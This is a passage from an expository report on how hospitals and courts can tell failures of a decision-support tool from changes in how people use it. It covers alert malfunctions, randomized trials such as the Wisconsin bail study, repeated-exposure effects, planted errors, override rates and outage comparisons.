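Hospitals have had similar failures in older alerts that use hand-written rules without AI. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered alerts, while new patients never did. The number of alerts fell slowly, so nobody noticed until February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration. The researchers estimate that about 9,800 alerts had failed to appear by then.

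The rule had not changed, so running old cases through the current system would not have revealed the fault. Those cases carried the old code, and the alert would have worked for them.

A second alert, for lead tests in two-year-olds, failed because someone had edited its rule, apparently by accident. The edit added conditions on sex and smoking status but left their values blank, so no child could meet them. Over 850 days, an estimated 177,000 alerts failed to appear, though many would have been repeats for the same child. Staff were supposed to record every edit by hand, but their log had no entry for this one. There was also an automatic log, but because of a software fault the researchers could not reconstruct the order of the edits and had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

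By contrast, users immediately reported the problem when a software upgrade produced about 860,000 unwanted alerts, including one suggesting a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Missing alerts are harder to notice because they don't interrupt anyone. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues later collected 68 cases from 14 American sites, 37 of them discovered by users. In 31 cases the alert had worked at first and failed later. For four days, one hospital received no advice from an outside service on whether scans were appropriate, and nobody complained. Staff learned of the failure from an automatic monitor, which detected that alerts had dropped from more than 1,000 a day to zero.

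A faulty alert can also make its users look careless. In another of the 68 cases, staff in an emergency department kept overriding a suggestion to give insulin. They explained in their comments that the patient had already received insulin. The alert had failed to register some earlier doses. A count of overrides alone would have suggested alert fatigue.

### The records a hospital would need

To find a fault between the model and the user, a hospital needs to know what the tool received, how it was set up and what appeared on the screen in each case.

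| Record | What it helps to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and the surrounding software | Whether a decline began or ended with a release | Version 2.1.101 of Claude Code fixed the reasoning bug |
| Settings, and whether the user chose them | Whether a default is to blame | High effort on every request ruled out the new default |
| Full text of prompts and rules | Whether someone changed the instructions | The blank conditions in the lead-test alert |
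| Inputs as the tool received them | Whether a data feed or code changed | The new code for amiodarone |
| What the user saw, and when | Whether the tool was silent or the user ignored it | The scan advice that never arrived |

A version number alone doesn't fully identify what a person is using. Anthropic publishes release notes for each version of Claude Code, but two people with the same version may have different settings, or one may be part of an experiment run from the company's servers. A different model may also do some of the work. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints from users that Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expect, and that they can see this only in detailed logs. One user warned that in an automated process, the resulting errors may not surface until several steps later. The log should therefore record which model handled each request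 and with what settings.

The hospital should also test its logs before it needs them, for instance by making a harmless change to a rule and checking that someone else can reconstruct the change from the logs. It needs to record when the tool shows no alert, because a log of overrides contains only alerts that staff saw. If the log includes every score and whether an alert followed, then when staff miss a patient's deterioration, the hospital can check whether the tool failed to compute a high score, computed one but showed no alert, or showed an alert that the nurse dismissed.

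None of these records contain what nurses expected of the tool. After an update, the hospital can run both versions on the same recent cases and separate the errors both make from those only the new one makes. If nurses catch half of the familiar errors but only a fifth of the new ones, they may be relying on what they learned from the old version, and telling them where the new version fails could help. Or the new errors may simply be harder to spot, in which case nurses who joined after the update should miss them about as often as everyone else.

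## Which experiments can separate the tool from its use?

A hospital can't tell from its logs what a nurse would have done without an alert. But it can estimate what nurses do on average without the tool's advice by randomly showing or hiding that advice in each case. With enough cases, both groups will contain similar patients and staff, so a large difference in results probably comes from the advice.

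### A trial in a Wisconsin court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, known as a signature bond, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the county's bail trial, mentioned earlier. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the PSA printout only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't influence the numbering, so the assignment was close to random.

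The first analysis covered 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the trial. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. They also found evidence, which they described as only suggestive, that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

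Equal numbers of releases don't rule out a benefit, because the judge could have released the same number of people but chosen them better. To find out, the researchers needed to know how many decisions were wrong.

### Outcomes seen only after certain decisions

If a judge releases someone on a signature bond, the court can later see whether that person commits a crime, but if the judge demands cash, nobody learns what would have happened on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it at a company that made small loans. The company knew which approved borrowers had repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Similarly, when nurses on a ward treat the patients a tool has flagged, nobody learns what would have happened to those patients without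 treatment.

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A harmful release is a signature bond followed by a crime, and needless bail is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Needless bail can't be counted directly, but the trial can still show whether the PSA made it more or less common. Because assignment was random, the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. The judge gives each of these people either a signature bond or cash bail. So if the PSA raises the share correctly given a signature bond by one percentage point, it must lower the share given needless bail by one point.

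The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how this works:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail, outcome on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Harmful releases fell by 1.1 points. Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so needless bail fell by the same amount. If both errors count equally, the error rate fell by about 1.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.0 to a rise of 5.5, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

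The method rests on three assumptions:

- Chance decides which cases come with advice, and every case could have gone either way. (Without random assignment, researchers have to assume that the recorded facts account for any relevant difference between the groups.)
- The advice affects the outcome only through the decision. This would fail if the judge told people about their scores and the news changed their behavior. On a ward, it would fail if an alert also paged a doctor who treated the patient whatever the nurse decided.
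- Advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases.

Researchers don't have to know everything the judge knew. This is a real advantage over the monitoring methods that rely on untreated patients.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because people learn from advice. A judge who has read hundreds of PSA printouts may start to weigh criminal history as the PSA does, even in cases without a printout. Limiting the analysis to first arrests doesn't prevent this. Imai and colleagues looked for this carryover and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect it.

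The definition of a correct decision is also narrow because it depends only on what would happen after release. Bail for someone who would commit a crime either way counts as correct, even though it prevents nothing. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose also considering what would happen under bail, so that an evaluation can credit bail that prevents a crime and count bail that leads to one as harmful. This requires the stronger assumption that researchers can account for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. Imai, Shin and colleagues consider this assumption plausible for a later trial in Utah, where judges decided from paper files that the researchers could also read.

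That trial, with 9,855 cases, also shows how much the effect of advice can depend on who receives it. The PSA was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin but much more lenient than the judges in Utah. Utah judges released people without bail in 18.3% of cases without the PSA and in 23.6% with it. A hospital therefore can't assume that a benefit measured at another hospital will be the same for its own nurses.

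### Estimating how the tool would do alone

Judges in Dane County made every decision themselves, but researchers can still work out what the PSA recommended in each case and compare that with the judge's decision. In 195 of the cases without a printout, the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash, so researchers can tell from the later outcome which was right. In another 89, the judge demanded cash and the PSA recommended a signature bond, so researchers can't observe what would have happened on a signature bond.

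If all 89 people would have committed crimes, the judge was right every time, and if none would have, the PSA was right every time. The uncertainty about these cases alone means that the difference in error rates between the PSA and the judge could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining evidence from both halves of the trial.

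They found that the PSA alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions. Which is preferable depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a harmful release. If the harm is a violent crime, the judge was preferable when needless bail was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as the release. If the harm is a missed court date, the threshold was 1.63. Below these values, it was unclear from the data which was better. An open language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each person.

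The researchers then looked for cases in which the judge should see the PSA. Under the best rule they found, the judge would see it only for people with many risk factors, and the error rate would fall by about one point. All these results are provisional because they use only about 40% of the trial's cases.

A hospital could run a similar trial in two different years and find that showing the alerts no longer helps. It still wouldn't know whether the tool had become less useful to anyone or whether using it had changed the nurses.

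### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with different histories of use at the same moment. Suppose the imaginary hospital randomly assigns its nurses to four groups for a year. In month 12, the groups make these shares of decisions correctly:

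| Nurses' history with the tool | Correct decisions in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 72% |
| Got it for the first time this month | 79% |
| Have had it all year | 73% |
| Had it for 11 months and lost it this month | 69% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects:

| Effect | Comparison | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All year against never | 73 − 72 = +1 |
| Immediate | First month against never | 79 − 72 = +7 |
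| Habituation | All year against first month | 73 − 79 = −6 |
| Skilling | Just lost it against never | 69 − 72 = −3 |

The global effect is the benefit the hospital gets from the tool compared with never having adopted it. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the first-time users' score cancels out: (79 − 72) + (73 − 79) = 73 − 72.

In month 1, everyone with the tool is a first-time user, so there is no habituation. Suppose nurses with the tool were right 78% of the time that month and those without it 70%, a benefit of 8 points. By month 12 the benefit is 1 point. The change is therefore

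change in benefit = change in immediate effect + habituation = (7 − 8) + (−6) = −7.

Repeated use accounts for six of the seven points lost. Unlike the earlier split between tool and use, this one doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Only one order is possible, because the other would require nurses who already had a year's experience with the tool in the first month.

The one-point fall in the immediate effect doesn't necessarily mean the tool is faulty. Wang and Baiocchi attribute such changes to factors other than repeated use of the tool, such as different patients, fewer resources or staff who have gained general experience. In the example, nurses without the tool improved from 70% to 72%, which left the tool less room to help. A large fall would be a reason to test the model on recent cases, but it wouldn't prove that the model had drifted.

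Model drift can increase the habituation effect even if experienced users' habits stay the same. If the model gets worse, new users who still check its output may catch the extra errors, while experienced users who have stopped checking miss them. The hospital can check for this by measuring the tool's standalone accuracy in both months.

The skilling effect helps managers decide whether to switch the tool off. Nurses who have had it all year are right 73% of the time, and those who have just lost it are right 69% of the time, so switching it off would lower accuracy by four percentage points, at least at first. Managers could underestimate this loss if they looked only at the hospital's one-point gain over never having adopted the tool.

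The habituation effect alone doesn't show whether nurses have come to follow the tool too readily or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users, and they also describe a way to examine the cases in which advice changes a decision. Suppose first-time users switch to the tool's answer in 20% of cases, and switching raises their accuracy in those cases by 35 percentage points. Their overall accuracy then rises by 7 points. Among experienced nurses, that gain could fall to 1 point because they switch in fewer than 3% of cases, which would suggest neglect. Or they might still switch in 20% of cases but gain only 5 points in those cases, which would suggest that they now accept advice less selectively. This calculation assumes that advice never pushes anyone towards the opposite answer.

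### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects over time, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design, which randomly assigns people to different schedules. Some people have the tool throughout, and some never have it. Others start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Each period includes people who have just gained the tool, people who have just lost it, and people who have always or never had it up to then.

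The design needs many users. With monthly changes over a year, there are 24 schedules: always, never, 11 starting dates and 11 stopping dates. If a hospital divides 120 nurses equally among them and each nurse makes 50 decisions a month, each schedule has five nurses and 250 decisions a month. The habituation estimate for month 12 then compares 250 decisions by first-time users with 250 by nurses who have had the tool all year. Even if the nurses were equally skilled, an estimate of −6 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

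A hospital that only wants to know what changed between the beginning and end of the year could use just the four groups in the worked example. Each would have 30 nurses, and the margin would shrink to about 3.1 points. But the hospital wouldn't see when the decline began, which might have helped it connect the decline with a particular event.

Nurses also talk to one another, share patients and compete for beds. If those with the tool call more doctors to the bedside, patients of nurses without it may wait longer. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole wards or hospitals when such effects are likely. But 120 nurses might work in only six wards, which is too few for 24 schedules and barely enough for four.

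### Randomizing case by case

The Dane County design is much cheaper to run because each person decides some cases with advice and some without. But when people adapt to the tool, the design can give a biased estimate of what would happen if they always had it. Someone who sees advice in half the cases gets only about half the usual exposure, and decides the other cases having already used the tool.

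In the worked example, suppose half the exposure produces half the habituation and half the skilling effect. Nurses would then be right in 72 + 7 − 3 = 76% of cases with advice and 72 − 1.5 = 70.5% without it. The trial would show a benefit of 5.5 points, but the real benefit of permanent use is 1 point.

The bias can also go the other way. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people follow the tool more often as they get used to it. After a long trial, the bias is

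−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of cases with advice, μ is the tool's standalone accuracy and β is how much more likely long exposure makes people to agree with the tool. If half the cases come with advice, the tool is right 85% of the time and β is 0.20, the trial understates the benefit by 7 points. In a second model, people lose confidence after each error they see, and the trial overstates the benefit.

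The model of growing deference leaves out the main harm of over-reliance. It assumes people are equally likely to agree with the tool whether it is right or wrong, so following any tool that is right more than half the time makes them more accurate. Real nurses may give up their own correct answers when they start to defer, so a hospital shouldn't rely on this model to predict the direction of the bias.

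Even if it is biased, a trial that assigns the tool case by case can still be the better choice for someone who wants only the average benefit. In simulations where users deferred to the tool more over time, the double wedge design was more accurate overall only with more than about 175 users when adaptation was strong, 833 when it was moderate and 3,678 when it was weak. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 users. But case-by-case assignment is a poor choice for diagnosing a decline, because it can't measure habituation without further assumptions about how people adapt.

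Few trials test for adaptation. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published since 2023 in which at least some people used an algorithm repeatedly, and only 51 examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after its removal. The count is approximate because an AI tool screened the papers and one person checked the results. Three quarters of the trials took place in artificial settings. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that people learn which sources to trust when they see the correct answer after each case. A trial without this feedback may therefore miss much of the adaptation that would happen on a ward.

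### Comparing two versions

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If the vendor updates it halfway, the change in the immediate effect will include the update's effect. Habituation may change as well, because experienced users learned their habits from the old version.

Their definitions suggest an extension that they don't discuss. The hospital could keep a frozen copy of the old version and randomly assign both experienced and first-time users to the old or the new one. Suppose it does this in month 12, just after an update, with these invented results:

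| | Old version | New version | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time users | 79% | 76% | −3 |
| Experienced users | 77% | 71% | −6 |
| Effect of experience | −2 | −5 | |

A before-and-after comparison would include only first-time users of the old version and, a year later, experienced users of the new one. In the table, those two groups are eight points apart. Three points come from the update's effect on first-time users, who have no habits to unlearn, and two come from experience with the old version. The other three appear only when experienced users use the new version. If old habits are the cause, the gap should shrink as these users learn where the new version fails.

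If the old version starts to help first-time users less, the update can't be the cause, just as with the frozen copy used to check for drift. This holds only if the hospital freezes the settings, prompts and alert thresholds along with the model. A broken data feed could still damage both versions, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Three-way splits like this need a lot of data. With 30 nurses in each of the four groups and 50 decisions per nurse, the extra three-point loss would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points, even if all the nurses were equally skilled. The hospital would have to run the test for several months, and the first-time users would gain experience with the tool during that time.

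If a hospital has already given everyone the tool, its only new users are recent hires. They may be younger than experienced staff or trained differently, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of using the tool. The hospital could still randomly assign versions of the tool within each group. This would show how the update affected each group, but not how much experience with the tool had changed anyone.

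Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, warn against comparing results before and after an update, because patients and care may have changed at the same time. For tools that change often, they recommend platform trials, in which researchers follow one continuing plan but can add a new version as another group and retire an old one. This avoids the problem as long as both versions are tested at the same time. But the trial won't separate the effects of the update from those of users' habits unless it also includes people with different amounts of experience. And if researchers retire the old version as soon as the new one seems better, they lose the comparison they would need if the tool's benefit later declined.

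It is hard to justify continuing to use a version once there is good evidence that it is worse. Fosset and colleagues advise setting rules in advance for pausing a model or returning to an earlier version. In their example, a sepsis model becomes poorly calibrated for patients aged 70 and over, so the hospital stops its alerts for that group only. It then tests a corrected version in silent deployment for seven days before restoring the alerts.

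### Switching the tool off

Short periods without the tool can show how well its users now work unaided. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose repeating such "AI-off" assessments and dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between them. If nurses working unaided are right in 72% of cases in January and 69% in July, their accuracy is falling by half a percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation that assumed reliance could erode skill, so it provides no evidence about how fast real skills fade.

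Performance may also fall between two assessments for other reasons, such as harder patients in July or a busier ward. The skilling effect avoids this problem by comparing nurses who have just lost the tool with nurses who have never had it, in the same month. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group. Most hospitals wouldn't have one either after a full rollout, but they could give nurses the same set of stored cases, or equally difficult ones, at each assessment.

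People may also behave differently because they know the tool is off. A nurse might check patients more carefully during a test week than during an unexpected outage, so the assessment would overstate how well the ward would cope with an outage. Turning the tool off without warning would be more realistic but more dangerous, because a nurse who expects an alert may take silence to mean that the patient is safe.

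Even announced periods carry some risk. If the tool still lowers experienced nurses' error rate by four percentage points, each nurse who makes 50 decisions without it will make about two more errors. The hospital could reduce the harm by hiding the tool's alerts from the nurse but showing them to a second clinician, who would step in if the nurse hadn't acted within a set time. The hospital would record whether the nurse had acted first. This would take staff time, and the hospital would have to choose a delay short enough to be safe but long enough to give the nurse a fair chance to act first.

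Testing nurses on stored or simulated cases poses no risk to patients, and every nurse can see the same cases. But a nurse who reads charts in a quiet room has no other patients to look after, so good results would suggest that the skill is intact without showing that the nurse still uses it on a busy shift.

### Planting errors

The hospital can also test how well people catch the tool's mistakes by giving them deliberately wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged legal cases from testimony, with support from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who gave their own judgement before seeing the wrong advice stayed closer to what the testimony indicated than those who saw the advice first. When the advice was correct, seeing it first appeared to improve accuracy in one experiment, but the difference wasn't significant in a second with more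 people and cases.

Planted errors help show whether a fall in *w*, the share of tool errors that staff correct, comes from the staff or from subtler errors. If the hospital uses the same planted errors, or a matched set, each year, their difficulty stays the same. If nurses catch 50% of them one year and 30% the next, the nurses or their working conditions must have changed. If they still catch 50% of the planted errors but only 30% of the tool's real ones, the real errors have probably become subtler.

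Giving the same test to experienced and first-time users would help explain habituation. If experienced nurses accept more planted errors, they have probably become too trusting. If they also reject more correct advice, they may have become worse at telling good advice from bad. The test should present advice in the same order as on the ward, because order seemed to affect the result in the legal experiments.

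Too many planted errors would change the behavior the hospital wants to measure. Suppose a nurse sees 200 outputs a month, of which 20 are wrong. Two planted errors a month per nurse would raise the error rate from 10% to about 11%, and 50 nurses would provide 1,200 tests in a year. Twenty planted errors a month per nurse would nearly double the error rate, and nurses might reasonably start to distrust the tool.

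Planting errors in the care of real patients is hard to defend. A false low score could delay treatment, and a false alarm could take a nurse away from someone who needs help. Repeated false alarms could also cause the alert fatigue that the hospital is trying to detect. Stored cases are safer, but nurses will know they are being tested and may look harder for mistakes. If the hospital mixes fictional patients into a live system, it must keep staff from giving them beds or ordering them drugs, and remove them from the data it uses to monitor or retrain the model.

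Staff should know in advance that such tests take place, even if they don't know when. Some may then be more careful, which would be good for patients but make the test less representative of ordinary work. If managers use the results to discipline individual nurses, staff may reject doubtful advice just to avoid being caught out. They would then catch a larger share of the planted errors even if their judgement hadn't improved. The hospital can detect this by including correct advice that looks equally doubtful and counting how often nurses reject it.

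## What can ordinary records show when no experiment is possible?

Many hospitals can't randomize alerts, because they have too few staff or because nobody will agree to hide warnings that may be helping. They can still learn a lot from ordinary records if these include, for each case, the tool's output, whether the user saw it, the user's own first judgement, the final decision and the outcome.

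Unless records include a nurse's first judgement, they can't show whether she followed an alert or would have acted anyway. They also need to include what users saw, because otherwise unread advice looks the same as rejected advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an AI tool at Penda Health, a healthcare provider in Kenya. Eight months after its introduction, clinicians had used it in 47% of visits, and some skipped it when they felt confident. In the other 53%, clinicians had not used the tool, so a decision that differed from the tool's was not an override.

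Even technology companies often lack some of these records. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people from banks, online retailers and technology firms. Teams in six groups tracked their models' predictions, but only four groups had teams that tracked the resulting actions, and four had teams that tracked outcomes. At one financial technology firm, staff recorded every configuration change, but nobody routinely compared the dates with shifts in the model's output. They once spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change.

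### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The *override rate* is the share of a tool's alerts or recommendations that users reject. It is easy to calculate, but a rise can have opposite meanings. Suppose the imaginary hospital's tool produces 1,000 alerts a year, and the override rate rises from 30% to 42%. Three different changes could produce the same rise:

| | True alerts rejected | False alerts rejected | Override rate |
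|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 50 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 30% |
| This year, if the tool got worse | 20 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 42% |
| This year, if staff grew tired of alerts | 110 of 500 | 310 of 500 | 42% |
| This year, if staff learned to spot false alerts | 50 of 500 | 370 of 500 | 42% |

If the tool got worse, more of its alerts are false, but staff dismiss the same share of true alerts and the same share of false alerts as before. If staff grew tired, they now dismiss 60 more true alerts than last year. If they learned to spot the tool's errors, they respond to 120 fewer false alerts and dismiss no more true ones, so nothing needs repair.

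One of these changes can also lead to another, since frequent false alerts cause alert fatigue. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a model for predicting heart failure readmissions that had an acceptable AUC but was wrong about most of the patients it flagged. The override rate for such a tool could rise over the first few months even though the tool had been equally poor from the start.

The override rate can also rise because different people are using the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer service agents at Alibaba in which the weakest fifth of agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions and the strongest fifth 18%. A team with equal numbers from both groups would leave about 71% of suggestions unused. If the weaker agents left, that figure would rise to 82%, even if the remaining agents used the tool exactly as before.

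A change in the tool's scores can have a similar effect. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If more families received middling scores, caseworkers would disagree with the tool more often even if they treated each score as before. A hospital can check for both effects by calculating the override rate separately for each range of scores and each group of staff.

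### Reviewing a sample of decisions

Expert reviewers can resolve part of the ambiguity by judging which alerts were true in a random sample. The sample should include both rejected and followed alerts. In the example above, reviewers would find these shares of true alerts:

| | Among rejected alerts | Among followed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 17% | 64% |
| If the tool got worse | 5% | 31% |
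| If staff grew tired of alerts | 26% | 67% |
| If staff learned to spot false alerts | 12% | 78% |

If a hospital reviewed only rejected alerts, the share that were true would fall both when the tool got worse and when staff learned to recognize false alerts. Reviewing the followed alerts as well distinguishes the two explanations. The samples still need to be fairly large, because with 100 rejected alerts in each, the difference between 26% and 12% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

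The hospital can also estimate the share of all alerts that were true by weighting the two samples according to how many alerts staff rejected and followed. If the tool got worse, this share is 0.42 × 5% + 0.58 × 31%, or about 20%. In the other two cases it is still 50%. To learn about patients the tool missed, reviewers would also need a sample of patients who had no alert.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports a review of 200 drug alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, which suggests that the alerts were a bigger problem than the doctors' attention. But the researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system may well have been higher.

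Hindsight can distort these reviews. A reviewer who knows that a patient collapsed an hour after a nurse dismissed an alert is likely to judge the nurse more harshly than if the patient had recovered. Suppose reviewers who know the outcomes criticize 80% of overrides that preceded a deterioration and 10% of the others. If 10 of 100 overrides preceded a deterioration last year, they criticize 8 + 9 = 17. If patients are sicker this year and 20 of 100 overrides preceded one, they criticize 16 + 8 = 24. The nurses appear to have become more careless, even if they used the information they had equally well in both years.

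To limit this effect, a hospital can show reviewers only what was in the patient's record at the time of the alert and ask whether dismissing it would have been reasonable. It can then reveal the outcome and ask whether the alert was true. The first answer is evidence about the nurse, and the second about the tool. But if staff treated the patient, the outcome may not show whether the alert was true. Reviewers also can't see anything the nurse noticed but nobody wrote down.

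Reviewers may also be influenced by what they know about the person they are judging. For *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, researchers reviewed 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, without knowing how often each prescriber overrode warnings. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. High agreement makes careless reviewing less likely, but reviewers who all know the outcome can agree because hindsight biases them in the same way.

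### When the tool and the user answer different questions

Override rates are easiest to interpret when the tool and the user are judging the same thing, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of reliance assume this match, which many clinical tools lack. The imaginary hospital's tool predicts deterioration, but the nurse has to decide what to do about it. She may believe the alert and not call a doctor because the patient already has a treatment plan. Or she may doubt it but check the patient again in half an hour. A log that records only calls to a doctor would count both as overrides, although in the second case the alert led her to recheck the patient.

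Sivaraman and colleagues describe several related problems. Clinicians may follow only part of a recommendation. A tool that clinicians rely on in a study may be useless in practice if its advice appears after they have placed an order. Wrong advice may lead to an extra test that turns out to help the patient. Clinicians may also use a tool in ways its designers didn't expect, such as to explain a decision to a colleague.

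This position paper doesn't measure how common these problems are. Its criticism applies to the earlier split between tool and use, because "right when the tool is wrong" has no clear meaning if the tool and the nurse answer different questions. The hospital can partly fix this by defining a correct decision as an action, such as examining a deteriorating patient within 30 minutes. Sivaraman and colleagues don't reject reliance measures entirely, but they recommend studying tools within clinicians' real work and measuring whether the tools help with clinicians' wider goals. Comparing patients' outcomes with and without a tool also avoids classifying each response as acceptance or rejection.

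### Users with and without access

The simplest comparison is between people who have a tool and people who don't. It is valid only if the two groups would have performed equally well without the tool, or if the analysis can adjust for the difference. It often fails because managers choose who gets the tool or users choose when to use it.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, show how large this problem can be. They studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 customer problems an hour, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But those who got it were resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, so 0.3 of the 0.8 difference was already there.

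Because agents got access at different times, the researchers could compare each agent's improvement with changes over the same months among agents who didn't have access yet. They also allowed for agents improving with experience. This reduced the estimated benefit to 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. The method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

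That assumption could fail here because managers decided who got access first. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the date when an agent's team first got access, which should depend less on the individual agent. The estimate rose to 0.55. The assistant probably helped, but the estimated benefit depends considerably on the method.

Radiologists' choice of when to use AI is a bigger concern in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of 463,094 women in Germany. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. If they used the AI more often for women who were more likely to have cancer, that would explain some of the difference, unless the analysis fully adjusted for it.

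### Updates that reach sites at different times

A hospital group can use difference-in-differences to examine a decline after an update. Suppose team accuracy falls from 91% to 87% at a hospital that installs the update in March, and from 90% to 89% over the same period at one that waits until June. The estimated effect of the update is −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points. If the update is responsible, the second hospital should see a similar fall after June.

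This comparison assumes that the two hospitals would have changed equally without the update. It can fail if the vendor updates the hospitals with the most complaints first, since their accuracy may already have been falling. It can also fail if the first hospital introduces new staff training or a new records system at the same time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a related comparison to check whether their AI assistant had become worse. Agents who joined the program later started with a newer version and benefited about as much in their first month as earlier agents had. Because the comparison covered only the first month, long experience with an older version could not affect the result. The comparison gives no sign of a decline in the assistant, but better training for later agents could have hidden a small one.

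### Outages

During an outage, the same people work without their usual tool, so their work can be compared with and without it. The comparison is valid if the outage is unrelated to the cases or to which staff are working. It often fails because systems tend to crash when they are busy, or because the same fault cuts off other information that staff need. A hospital network failure, for example, might stop both the alerts and the laboratory results.

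Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined several large outages of the AI assistant. In one, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The researchers couldn't link individual chats to whether the agent had solved the problem, so they measured how long each chat took.

Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster during outages than before they got it. Those who had used it for three months were faster, which suggests that they had learned from it. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely at first showed this improvement, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

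The size of this effect is open to doubt. Compared with before the assistant was introduced, chats took about 15–25% less time during outages and 10–15% less when the assistant was working. It would be odd if agents worked faster without help than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that outages were rare and not necessarily random, so agents may have dealt with different kinds of problems during them. Shorter chats are also not necessarily better.

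Performance during an outage doesn't show how staff would have done if they had never used the tool, because using it may have changed them. At the support company, using it seems to have made staff better at their work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 61% of participants with an AI assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. These participants later gave up on tasks more often than those who had no AI or had used it to aid their understanding. The groups had performed about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may have contributed.

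### New and experienced staff

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how staff responded to wrong scores. The county's child welfare hotline uses a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk. The fault set some facts about families to zero in the calculation, but staff could still see the correct facts in the county's records. Researchers later recalculated the scores.

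In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff had noticed many of the errors. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a call that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. They accepted 66% of these calls overall, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise.

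*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), however, concludes that both the public and government employees tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. The Allegheny staff had an advantage because they could look up the facts the tool had got wrong. They might do less well with errors they can't check this way.

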